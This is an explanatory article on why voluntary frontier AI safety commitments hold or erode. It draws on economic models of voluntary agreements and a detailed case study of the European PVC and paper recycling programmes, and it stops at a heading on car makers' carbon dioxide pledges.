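# When voluntary frontier AI safety commitments hold and when they erode

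## How voluntary agreements work and why firms keep or break them

A voluntary agreement is a promise by firms to meet a public goal that the law does not yet require. Industries have made such promises about plastics, cars, chemicals and mobile phones, often to a government that was considering a law. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 they have made a series of promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe. Few of these promises began as law, and a company that breaks one will usually not end up in court. Companies therefore need some other reason to keep their promises, and that reason can weaken.

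The main AI pledges up to December 2026 are these:

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agree to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), on testing, security and public reporting.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic brings out the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy is a safety framework: a developer's published account of how it tests models for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a risk threshold.
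- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promise to publish safety frameworks of their own.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic (2026) releases version 3.0 of its policy.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls.
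- 4 December 2026: LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles.

The newest of these agreements are too recent to judge. Older industrial agreements have had much longer to succeed or fail, and researchers, mostly in environmental economics and political science, have developed theories about them. Much of this theory applies to AI, though some of it needs adjusting.

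### Kinds of agreement and kinds of erosion

Definitions of "voluntary agreement" differ on whether a government has to be a party. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, limits the term to agreements between a public authority and private parties that go beyond what regulation requires. That would exclude a policy that an AI company writes alone and posts on its website, so a broader definition suits AI better. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) uses a broader OECD classification with three types. In a public voluntary programme, the government sets the goals and firms choose whether to join. In a negotiated agreement, firms and the government bargain over the terms. In a unilateral commitment, the firm draws up its own programme with no formal influence from the regulator, which is how most AI safety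 frameworks came about.

*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) distinguishes self-regulation, where firms write and run the rules themselves, from co-regulation, where a public authority shares in making them. It places "regulated self-regulation" between the two, in which firms still write the rules but a statute sets the frame. Recent laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks come close to this middle form.

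An agreement can erode, or lose its force, in four ways. Firms may fail to meet it, delay the deadline while keeping the target, or rewrite it in weaker terms. It may also lapse, either because its term runs out and nobody renews it or because the people who made it stop mentioning it.

A company can avoid breaching a commitment by rewriting it before doing what it originally promised not to do. A missed target is easy to spot if the promise included a number and a date, but a rewrite is much harder to judge, since a promise made early about a fast-moving technology may well deserve revision. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a promise to stop training past a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive gave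 the pace of competitors as part of the reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A few months later, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

### The shadow of hierarchy

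Political scientists usually explain firms' voluntary commitments by the state's power to compel the same behavior. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, following the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, use "hierarchy" to mean the legislative and executive decisions by which a government steers from above. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the influence these decisions have on firms before the government makes them. Legislators can threaten a law that the industry would dislike, and they can also offer inducements. Firms respond to a threat based on how likely the law is and what it would contain, so the threat has no effect if nobody expects the law to pass.

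A government can use the threat of intervention early to get an agreement started. It can help run the agreement, or announce that it will step in only if the industry fails. In July 2023 the White House published the first AI pledges and said in the same document that it intended to pursue bipartisan legislation.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl analyse the relationship as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the state) hands a task to another (the agent, here a firm) that knows more about it. The state may delegate because it lacks expertise or time, or because it wants a policy to outlast the next change of government. But it risks picking firms that were never going to deliver (adverse selection), and firms may slacken once they have the job (moral hazard). The contract is also incomplete, because nobody can write down in advance what a firm should do in every situation.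 The two sides therefore need a way to adjust the terms and settle disputes, which an informal promise may not include.

The state can limit the damage by inspecting constantly, which the literature calls police patrol, by arranging for others to raise the alarm, or by maintaining the threat of a new law. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that agents shirk less when a principal uses more of these instruments, and that the principal has less control in more technically complex fields. They also hypothesize that an agent can more easily alter the contract, in practice or in writing, when several principals want different things from it.

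AI looks like a hard case on all of these. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper that compares several ways of governing AI, finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier developers combine the widest gap in capability with the weakest institutional design in its sample. The developers define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. They also answer to several governments, whose policies can change. The same paper recounts that an executive order of January 2025 revoked federal AI safety requirements set by the previous administration. This complicates the idea of delegating to protect a policy from elections, because an election leaves the text of a voluntary agreement intact but may remove the threat of regulation behind it.

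### Why firms sign

Firms decide separately whether to sign an agreement and whether to keep it, sometimes years apart. A firm signs when the agreement looks better than what would happen without one, and keeps its promise if doing so still looks better than breaking it when the time comes to act. By then the minister who threatened regulation may have left office, and the firm has already had any delay or goodwill it could gain by signing. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report a study of the European PVC and paper industries in which the threat of law made firms willing to sign, but at least a weak threat had to continue for them to carry out the promise, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

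Much of the economics of voluntary agreements covers only their signing. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built the model that much later work extends. In it, a regulator wants a firm to cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, a law passes with some probability, which the model takes as given. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely. If the probability is high enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

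Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that cutting x units of pollution costs the firm x squared, and that the threatened law would require a cut of 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the law has an even chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is 50 and the regulator's expected cut is 5 units. A certain cut of 5 units would cost the firm only 25, and the firm would accept a cut of up to about 7 units, which would cost about 50. Any deal between 5 and 7 units is therefore better for both of them than waiting to see whether the law passes (assuming that the regulator values every unit equally). If the chance of the law passing falls to one in five, the range of possible deals falls to between 2 and about 4.5 units. The two sides can still reach an agreement, but it commits the firm to much less, so the existence of a pledge is poor evidence of a serious threat, and its strictness is better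 evidence.

Most of these models assume everyone knows how likely a law is. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) instead considers uncertainty about whether an advocacy group will trigger legislative action and whether a proposed bill will pass. More uncertainty of either kind can reduce or increase what an industry does voluntarily. The possibility of an increase counts against the common view that an industry acts only under a strong and credible threat. The mixed effect is also a reason not to read too much precision into any account of legislative odds, including the one below.

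### Why firms perform, or do not

Glachant's model accounts for the fact that almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature and ask for the law that the agreement had put off. That takes time, and firms care less about later costs. In his model, a firm keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the law would, plus what the firm would spend lobbying over that law, with both amounts discounted for the delay.

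Suppose the law would cost a firm 80 and the lobbying 20, and the firm counts a future cost at 70 per cent of its size. Delaying the total cost of 100 reduces it to 70 in the firm's eyes, so the firm will keep a promise that costs 60 and break one that costs 90. It will sign both. Even honouring the more expensive agreement would save it 10 compared with having the law straight away, and signing that agreement and then ignoring it would save 30.

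Glachant proves more generally that any firm that discounts the future at all is willing to sign any agreement, however strict, either because the agreement costs less than the law or because the firm doesn't intend to keep it. A regulator who can't tell how patient a firm is must therefore choose between a modest agreement that even an impatient firm would keep and a stricter one that the firm might break. In the worst cases, the regulator does better to ask for the law immediately.

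If enforcement is perfect, some voluntary agreement is always better than the law the legislature would actually pass, because the firm saves its lobbying money and will accept a stricter target in return. Glachant concludes that a legislative threat is an efficient way to bring about voluntary agreements, and that the problems come from imperfect enforcement.

A legislature that lobbyists can easily influence would write a weak law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking it. In the 2004 paper, agreements compare best with legislation when lobbying has moderate influence, at least in the simplest version of the model. According to the abstract of the later journal article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), they do well when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.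 The lobbying result apparently depends on the model's setup. The discounting result is easier to trust because it follows directly from the punishment coming late.

Frontier developers may have unusual reasons to be impatient. A company that expects market leadership to be decided in the next two years has little reason to worry about a law that is three years away.

### Free-riding

Voluntary agreements are more complicated when the threat of legislation applies to a whole industry rather than one firm, because every firm benefits if the law isn't passed, whether or not it helped prevent it. Firms can therefore free-ride, which means enjoying that benefit while leaving the cost to others. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely to be reached.

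Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they don't meet that target voluntarily. A firm earns $100 if it makes no cuts and there is no tax, and $64 under the tax. If both firms cut by 2 units, each earns $96. If only one firm cuts, it has to cut by 4 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100.

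Splitting the cuts evenly would leave each firm with $96, but this outcome is not stable, because either firm can stop cutting, leave the other to make up the shortfall and collect $100. It is stable for one firm to make all the cuts, because the $84 it keeps is more than the $64 it would get if it stopped too. Dawson and Segerson get a similar result with many firms, where a sub-group keeps the promise and the rest free-ride. The industry still meets its target, but dividing the work this way is inefficient. The two firms end up with $184 between them, against $192 before tax if they had split the work evenly. With a stricter target of 12 units, there is another stable outcome, in which neither firm cuts anything and both pay the tax.

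Free-riding may do more damage in practice than this suggests. In a survey quoted by Dawson and Segerson, the European Environment Agency warned that free-riding by small firms inside trade associations might do little direct harm to the environment but could cause the whole agreement to collapse.

The result is also hard to apply to AI because safety efforts mostly do not add up across developers the way pollution cuts do, where one factory's extra cut makes up for another's failure. Careful testing by one developer does not make a rival's untested model safe, so a conscientious subgroup cannot fulfil the promise for everyone else.

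### A simplified rule

The pieces so far fit into a single inequality. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published model. A firm keeps its promise when

c ≤ m + q × d × L

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise and m is the firm's own gain from keeping it, such as goodwill among customers. The other three terms describe the threat: q is the chance that someone notices a breach, d is how much a noticed breach raises the chance of a law, and L is the firm's loss from that law.

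If c = 10, m = 2, q = 0.8, d = 0.3 and L = 60, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 60, or 16.4. That is more than 10, so the firm keeps its promise. The table changes one value at a time from this starting point, except in the last row, which raises m and also removes the threat.

| Situation | Change | Right-hand side | What the firm does (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 16.4 | keeps the promise |
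| Fading threat | d = 0.1 | 6.8 | breaks it |
| Weak monitoring | q = 0.4 | 9.2 | breaks it |
| Crowded industry | d = 0.03 | 3.4 | breaks it |
| Own benefit, no threat | m = 12, d = 0 | 12 | keeps the promise |

The three terms of the threat multiply, so if any one of them is zero, there is no threat. For example, a harsh law does not deter a firm whose breaches nobody can see. If none of the terms is zero, raising one can make up for a fall in another. With monitoring at 0.4, the promise would hold again if the law cost the firm at least 67 instead of 60. The starting case is also fairly close to the tipping points. The firm stops keeping the promise once d drops below about 0.17 or q below about 0.44, and its outward behaviour may not change before then.

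In an industry with many firms, d is low because one firm's breach barely changes the chance of a law. This is free-riding again, and Dawson and Segerson's two firms fit the rule. While the other firm stands ready to cover the shortfall, a breach brings no tax, so d is 0 and saving $4 is enough reason to stop cutting. Once the other firm has stopped, a breach by the remaining one is certain to bring the tax, so d is 1 and it is worth spending $16 to avoid losing $36.

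The last row requires no government involvement. Dawson and Segerson mention firms that profit from a market for greener products or from public goodwill. For AI, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-maximising developers without a government and finds conditions under which they slow down on their own. In the pattern it describes, the leading developer advances a chosen distance beyond the current level of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Two developers that are level both pause, unless they have already gone too far beyond what is safe. A developer that is behind always races. Even very fast progress in safety does not rule out everyone racing.

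This points to a weakness in the rule, which treats c as a fixed number. In an AI race, the cost of restraint includes the ground a company loses to unrestrained rivals, and is probably highest for companies already behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Some developers account for this in their commitments with a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard, or makes its restraint conditional, depending on what rivals do.

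A large firm might expect a law to hurt its smaller competitors more than itself. L, the firm's loss from the law, is then small or even negative, and threatening the firm with the law achieves nothing. L is also smaller for Glachant's impatient firm, because a loss years away counts for less today.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

Industry concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market or, in AI, for the most capable models. High concentration seems likely to help a promise hold. A few companies can agree on terms more easily than hundreds can. They hire from the same pool of people and study each other's products, so they have a fair chance of noticing when one of them breaks its promise, which raises q. A breach by one of so few companies is also conspicuous enough to change a legislator's mind, which raises d. President Trump was counting on something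 like this when he told reporters in September 2026 that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

But firms that can organise to keep a promise can also organise against the state. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesise that agents who are well organised and in touch with each other are in a stronger position towards their principal and so can shirk more easily. They had national actors facing the European Union in mind, but the logic is general. Lobbying also has a free-rider problem, because a weaker bill benefits every firm in an industry, including those that didn't pay the lobbyists. A small group overcomes this problem for the same reasons that it overcomes free-riding on safety. Successful lobbying lowers L by softening the bill and lowers d by making the legislature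 more reluctant.

Mutual policing also has a limit, because a company that sees a rival break the promise can quietly do the same instead of reporting it. If all the companies want to be rid of the promise, they have good reason to stay silent, and an outsider would see very little. Policing by rivals seems most likely to work when the firms want different things, for instance when one would gain from the law that the others fear. It is unclear from theory which of the two effects of concentration is larger.

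### Promises with penalties in an AI race

So far the only punishment for a breach has been a law that might come later. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, consider what happens if breaking the promise itself carries a penalty. Their model is a race between two developers that takes about 100 rounds, with a large prize at the end. In every round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at a speed of 1, compared with 1.5 for unsafe work in the main results. The faster developer also takes a larger share of the income along the way. A developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning the most.

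Without promises, the outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. At a speed of 1.5, safe work is better for the pair if the probability of disaster is above about 78 per cent, and the developers drift towards it without intervention. Below about 33 per cent, fast, unsafe work is better for both in the model. Between these two thresholds, the developers would do better if both worked safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. In the model, a regulator has a reason to step in only in this middle range.

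Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safe work before the race starts, but the commitment stands only if both accept it. If a developer commits and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes a cheater also loses some of its own speed. A developer that declines to commit can race as it likes without penalty.

Letting developers decline to commit is useful because punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise, suppresses fast work even where the risk is low. Voluntary promises with penalties for breaking them avoid this. In the dilemma range they also reduce unsafe work, most clearly where punishment is not very efficient. This is partly because developers who are willing to commit will work unsafely when they face one who isn't, so refusing brings no advantage. But when punishing a developer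 for breaking its promise slows the punisher just as much, some developers sign, race anyway and benefit from it.

This result does not support voluntary pledges in general. Han and colleagues say that a voluntary approach needs enforcement to be effective, and they place their scheme closer to law than to ordinary codes of conduct. Every breach in the model is detected, so q is always 1. The model also has only two developers, and the range in which safety prevails unaided disappeared in an earlier version with more. The most serious limitation is that only the developer who causes a disaster bears the losses, while harm to the public is left out of the payoffs. A one-in-four chance of disaster can therefore count as worth the risk for everyone concerned, which may fairly describe a failed product launch but not an accident that harms people outside the race.

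## The European PVC and paper recycling agreements

In 2000 two European industries promised to recycle more of what they sold. Makers of PVC, a plastic common in window frames, pipes and cables, signed a ten-year programme called Vinyl 2010. The paper industry launched the European Declaration on Paper Recovery. Héritier and Eckert (2008) examined both agreements in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, the study mentioned earlier in which a threat of legislation led firms to sign and then faded.

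Héritier and Eckert compared six cases: the PVC and paper industries, each at European Union level, in Germany and in the United Kingdom. They interviewed 46 people and tested six hypotheses about why firms regulate themselves and how well it works. The explanations they considered included the threat of legislation, pressure from campaigners and the profit firms could make by keeping their promises. All six cases provide evidence on why firms sign, but the researchers followed only the two EU-level agreements into implementation, so their findings on performance rest on those two.

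*Wirtschaftliche Akteure im Recht* (Eckert 2020) restates an earlier assumption that firms would most like to have no rules, and prefer self-regulation to legislation. They are assumed to like co-regulation least, because it combines the work of running a scheme with binding demands from the state. A firm with these preferences will not regulate itself until something outside the industry makes it doubtful that the firm can go on without rules.

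### Why the two industries signed

PVC makers had good reason to expect a law. Greenpeace, which wanted a complete ban on PVC, had campaigned against it through the 1980s and 1990s. It never got that ban, but Eckert recounts that its campaign against phthalates (chemicals that soften PVC) in babies' toys won temporary bans and, some years later, a permanent one. By early 2000 the Commission was also working on a Green Paper (a consultation document that often comes before legislation) about PVC as a whole. The industry's four trade associations signed their commitment in March 2000, shortly before the Green Paper came out.

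The commitment covered factory emissions, the phasing out of lead and cadmium additives, and recycling. Its best-known promise, as worded in October 2001, was to recycle 200,000 tonnes of post-consumer waste (discarded products rather than factory offcuts) in 2010. This tonnage would be in addition to what the industry had recycled in 1999 and what EU directives on packaging, scrap cars and electronic waste required.

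The target was precise but not very large. According to Vinyl 2010's *Progress Report 2011* (2011), Europe consumed about 5.4 million tonnes of PVC resin in 2010, so the promised tonnage was less than 4 per cent of a year's consumption. This comparison understates the target a little, because pipes and window frames stay in use for decades and much less PVC becomes waste each year than manufacturers sell. Even so, the target fell short of a promise to recycle most of the material.

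The paper industry signed under a vaguer threat. Its declaration promised that by 2005 Europe would recycle 56 per cent of the paper and board it consumed. According to CORDIS's *Big Jump in 2001 European Recycling Rate*, this required recycling an extra 10 million tonnes. The vague threat was apparently enough, which fits Lyon and Maxwell's point that uncertainty about a law can increase voluntary action. A simpler explanation is that the paper industry had less to lose by promising.

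The British PVC agreement is the only one of the six that the industry signed under pressure from campaigners with no legislative threat behind them. A campaign can hurt a manufacturer by putting customers off its product, and an agreement is one way to reassure those customers. In the keep-or-break rule, this pressure raises m, the firm's own gain.

Generalizing from this one agreement would be risky. In a companion article, *Self-Regulation by Associations* (2009), Héritier and Eckert find that a regulatory threat matters for getting an industry association to act, but that the evidence on campaigns is less clear. The two pressures are also hard to separate at EU level because Greenpeace was campaigning for the laws that the industry feared.

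### Results by the middle of the decade

By its midterm review in 2005, the programme had reached 38,800 tonnes of PVC recycling, less than a fifth of its target. The figure reached 83,000 tonnes by the end of 2006, and in MHW Magazine's *Vinyl 2010 doubles PVC recycling for second year*, the industry presented this as evidence that its approach to self-regulation was working.

Paper did much better, and the industry seems to have met its target on time or very nearly. The recycling rate was already 52.1 per cent in 2001, and Héritier and Eckert count the 56 per cent target as met on time. Other figures for the end of the period are slightly lower. EUWID's *CEPI* (2006) reported a preliminary rate of 55.7 per cent for 2005 and said the industry had nearly achieved its goal, while CORDIS's *Industry launches ambitious paper recycling target for Europe* gives 55.4 per cent. On the lower figure,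 the industry fell short by about half a million tonnes. That is more than twice the PVC industry's entire target, but only about 1 per cent of the 46.6 million tonnes of paper that Europe recycled that year.

Héritier and Eckert attribute the paper industry's much better results to market incentives. Paper mills use recovered paper as a raw material, so recycling was profitable for them. PVC makers had much less to gain. They had to build collection and recycling systems largely at their own expense, for a material that comes back decades later and is often mixed with other materials. Public control cannot explain the difference, because it was weak in both industries.

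Market gain can therefore take the place of control, but this also makes it hard to credit the paper declaration with very much. If recycling was profitable, mills would have done a good deal of it without signing anything, and the industry may have promised only what it was going to do anyway. We can't observe how much European paper would have been recycled in 2005 without the declaration.

The paper industry also met its next two targets. It aimed for a recycling rate of 66 per cent by 2010 and passed that in 2008. (The rate rose by some 11 points in three years, so a change in the counting method may have contributed.) It then promised 70 per cent by 2015 and reached 71.5 per cent, according to Cepi's *ERPC Monitoring Report 2015* (2016). Cepi's *The Paper value chain is ready to take circularity to a new level* announced the current target of 76 per cent by 2030. The industry has kept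 renewing and raising its targets over two decades with little outside pressure, so it probably finds them worth meeting.

### How control over PVC weakened

On paper, the PVC agreement had respectable oversight. A monitoring committee, chaired by a professor at the Free University of Brussels, met twice a year and published its minutes. It included representatives of the Commission, the European Parliament, trade unions, consumer groups and the industry. The committee started work in 2003, three years after the industry signed the agreement. Its role was to give advice, comments and suggestions.

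The public officials involved in this arrangement gradually lost interest, and members of the European Parliament stopped attending the committee's meetings. The Commission's environment and industry departments also disagreed about PVC. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect companies to have more freedom when the authority they answer to is divided in this way.

Political attention moved to REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, then taking shape. Eckert adds that REACH took up most of the resources of people working on environmental policy. It also shifted their aim from regulating particular materials to assessing chemical risks across all industries. The Commission dropped the idea of a PVC-specific law.

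Greenpeace's pressure had helped to produce the promise, but the group did not follow up on the agreement. Because it wanted to get rid of PVC, it may have had little reason to spend years checking recycling tonnages for a programme designed to keep PVC on the market. A signing ceremony also attracts more attention than an annual progress report. In 2010, the industry held five of the committee's twelve seats. The other members included a trade unionist and a consumer representative, but nobody from an environmental campaign group.

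A breach had therefore become less likely to be noticed, and less likely to lead to a law if it was. In Héritier and Eckert's account, once the industry had averted the legislation, it carried out its promise under only a weak threat of government intervention (a weak "shadow of hierarchy").

Part of the programme remained under legal threat after the early 2000s. REACH distracted officials from PVC as a material but put the chemicals inside it under closer scrutiny, and the industry did well on its promises about those chemicals. Manufacturers cut their use of lead stabilisers in the 15 older member states by 75.9 per cent between 2000 and 2010, reaching their target of 50 per cent two years early. Regulation may not explain that fall, because calcium-based stabilisers were a ready substitute for lead. But Vinyl 2010 itself gives REACH and official risk assessments as reasons why manufacturers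 moved to different plasticisers.

### Thirteen resin makers and 21,000 converters

Thirteen companies made almost all the PVC resin in the EU, and eleven made more than 98 per cent of the stabilisers sold in Europe. But about 21,000 converters, many of them small, turned the resin into pipes, floors and window frames. The paper industry had no similarly small group of producers, since hundreds of companies ran paper mills.

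A resin maker that abandoned the programme would have been noticed, but a small converter could ignore it, pay nothing and still benefit if the EU did not regulate PVC. At the end of 2007 the industry created the Vinyl Foundation to collect converters' contributions more efficiently, and the foundation published a list of the firms that paid. It raised €780,000 in 2010, about 12 per cent of the programme's spending that year and an average of €37 per converter across all 21,000.

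Publishing contributors' names is a mild response to free-riding, but associations have few stronger ones. *Self-Regulation by Associations* distinguishes between two kinds of conflict within an industry. When firms disagree about who should bear the cost, associations manage quite well, because they can write flexible terms and compensate the losers. Associations do worse when every firm would gain by cheating while the others comply, because they lack powerful sanctions. Vinyl 2010 had the advantage that a few large companies at the top of the supply chain could keep the programme going even if most converters contributed little.

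### The final count

Héritier and Eckert published their study two years before the PVC deadline, and the outcome was still in doubt in 2009. The industry recycled 190,324 tonnes that year, but the target was 200,000 tonnes on top of the roughly 40,000 it was already recycling in 1999. With one year left, it had therefore reached about 150,000 tonnes of the target. In MHW Magazine's *Sustainable development on track despite the Global Recession* (2009), Vinyl 2010's general manager called the 200,000 tonnes a "symbolic goal" and suggested that a lasting network of recyclers might matter more, which is how firms often talk shortly before they miss a target.

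The PVC industry met its recycling target. Recycling rose 37 per cent in 2010, to 260,842 tonnes, about 220,000 tonnes above the 1999 level. Old window frames and cables made up almost three quarters of the total. After the result was known, the chairman of the monitoring committee described the target as vital to the credibility of the whole commitment.

The PVC industry made its promise for the 15 countries then in the EU, extended it as the EU grew, and reported its final total for 27 countries, with some figures also covering Norway and Switzerland. The total beat the target by about 20,000 tonnes. If the added countries contributed more than that, the industry fell short of its original promise. Vinyl 2010 does not break the total down by country.

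The industry also chose and paid the outside checkers. KPMG audited the tonnage and found nothing significantly wrong, but it used Vinyl 2010's own definition of which waste counted. SGS, an inspection company, reviewed the rest of the progress report without examining the underlying data. These limits are ordinary for commissioned audits, and there is no sign that anyone invented the tonnage. The report also includes some failures. A separate audit of resin factories found full compliance with 90 per cent of the applicable standards, slightly worse than in the previous audit, and a recycling plant in Italy missed its target for the year.

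The final count shows that the PVC promise held, even though the 2005 and 2006 figures could have been read as evidence that it would fail for lack of profit and outside control. Héritier and Eckert's findings about signing still stand, as does their description of how the public authorities and campaigners lost interest. However, the case no longer supports the inference that fading control leads to a broken promise.

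The industry may have delivered for several reasons, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered. One is that the promise was cheap to keep, so even a weak threat was enough. The programme spent €6.6 million in 2010, or a little over €1.20 for each tonne of resin that Europe consumed, not counting companies' own spending on things like replacing lead. The target also had a number and a date, and the industry published its progress every year, so a failure in 2010 would have been obvious even to people who had not followed the programme. Finally, the industry was preparing a second ten-year programme, which would have been awkward to launch after missing the first one's target.

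The early verdict may also have come too soon for an industry that was starting from almost nothing. The paper industry had an established recycling business in 2000 and needed to expand it. PVC makers had to organise collection, find recyclers and solve technical problems before the tonnage could grow. One would expect slow progress and then a late surge, even if the companies were trying hard from the start. With only two agreements to compare, Héritier and Eckert could not separate this explanation from the one about market incentives.

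The study's reliance on industry interviewees seems less damaging. Many of the 46 people interviewed worked in the two industries. Such people know why their firms signed, but they also have reason to describe their own programme favourably. That bias would tend to hide weak control and slow progress, yet the study reported both.

### VinylPlus and the widening count

The successor programme, VinylPlus, began in 2011 with a much larger target. Its *Voluntary Commitment* (2011) promised to recycle 800,000 tonnes a year by 2020. It also promised "exact definitions" by the end of 2011, so the industry announced the target before settling what would count towards it. According to Interplas Insights' *VinylPlus reaches new record for EU PVC recycling in 2012* (2013), the definition VinylPlus then adopted included some factory waste and some of the waste that EU law already regulated, both of which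 Vinyl 2010 had excluded.

| Year | Tonnes recycled | Target | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 38,800 | 200,000 above the 1999 level in 2010 | post-consumer waste |
| 2006 | 83,000 | same | post-consumer waste |
| 2009 | 190,324 | same | post-consumer waste |
| 2010 | 260,842 | same | post-consumer waste |
| 2012 | 362,076 | 800,000 by 2020 | wider definition |
| 2018 | 739,525 | same | wider definition |
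| 2019 | 771,313 | same | wider definition |
| 2025 | 765,972 | 900,000 by 2025 | wider definition |

(The figures for 2005 and 2006 cover waste recycled through Vinyl 2010's own projects and may leave out what the industry was already recycling in 1999, so the growth up to 2009 may look steeper than it was.)

In September 2018 the Commission asked industries for recycling pledges, and VinylPlus pledged to recycle at least 900,000 tonnes a year by 2025 and a million by 2030, according to the United Nations' *Progress report for VinylPlus*. A year later recycling had reached 771,313 tonnes, which a later United Nations *Progress report for VinylPlus* describes as very close to the 2020 target. Growth then stopped, and Recovinyl's *European PVC Recycling Reaches 765,972 Tonnes in 2025* (2026) reports a total about 15 per cent below the 2025 pledge.

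Recovinyl, the industry organisation that counts the tonnage, announced this result as a sign of resilience and did not mention the missed target of 900,000 tonnes. It did mention the 2030 target of one million tonnes, which it says "will not happen" without simpler EU rules and more investment. BKV's *PVC industry drives circular economy forward* (2026) reports that VinylPlus reviewed its pledge in early 2026 and kept the 2030 target.

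The change in definition matters even more than the missed target. Only about 316,000 tonnes of the 2025 total, or 41.2 per cent, came from post-consumer waste. The total has almost tripled since 2010, but recycling of the kind that Vinyl 2010 promised has grown by only about a fifth, and even that may overstate the growth because the later figure can include regulated waste. Factory offcuts are clean, and recyclers know what is in them, so they are much easier to recycle than a thirty-year-old window frame. Recycling them is still useful, and VinylPlus did not hide the change in definition. But a reader who saw only the totals would badly overestimate how much more old PVC Europe recycles now.

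### The law that did not come

The industry also used Vinyl 2010 to keep PVC legal. Eckert describes it as a strategy to prevent restrictions by showing that PVC was safe and recyclable, and judges that it had some effect. The Commission was still considering rules for PVC as a material in 2000 and later shelved them. But REACH was taking up officials' time in the same years, so it is impossible to say how much the industry's efforts contributed.

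Eckert (2019) makes the broader argument in *Corporate Power and Regulation*, a book with case studies of the chemical, paper, home appliance, electronics and electricity industries. Much of the literature on the shadow of hierarchy is about how governments put pressure on firms, whereas Eckert examines what firms do on their own initiative to prevent, shape, make or revoke regulation. She concludes that they draw on their power as experts, innovators and operators. Vinyl 2010 is a good example, because PVC makers knew more about additives and recycling than officials did, developed the recycling technology, and ran the collection system that produced the figures everyone else relied on.

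This account fits the history of PVC better than one in which the state threatens and the industry simply reacts. It also explains why an industry might keep a promise after the original threat has faded, since it can use the programme to argue against the next proposal.

The argument does not always work. In January 2018, on the day the Commission announced its plastics strategy, the trade association PlasticsEurope launched a set of commitments called Plastics 2030. According to Eckert, the association deliberately copied the PVC industry's approach. The commitments included reaching 60 per cent reuse and recycling of plastic packaging by 2030. The EU still passed a law in 2019 banning a range of common single-use plastic products. Public anger about plastic in the oceans was intense, and the Commission had both the will and the capacity to legislate.

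Firms sometimes prefer the state's rules to their own, although Héritier and Eckert had assumed otherwise. In the 1990s, European makers of washing machines and other appliances had voluntary energy agreements that covered more than 90 per cent of the market. As the market became less concentrated, the leading manufacturers began to worry about free-riders and asked the Commission for binding rules, which then replaced all of these agreements. Makers of games consoles kept their voluntary agreement. Three companies dominate that market, which made an agreement easier to reach and run, but the negotiations still took six years, and environmental groups saw no added value in the result.

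The threat of legislation on PVC itself returned in 2022, when the Commission put "PVC and its additives" on its list of planned restrictions under REACH. VinylPlus called for the entry's removal, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission replaced it with a narrower one. Szombathy (2026), in *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe*, reports VinylPlus's view that the follow-up now seems to focus on certain phthalates and organotin compounds. If that view is right, PVC makers have again avoided a broad restriction on their material, less than a year after missing their 2025 recycling target.

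## The car makers' pledge on carbon dioxide, 1998 to 2009

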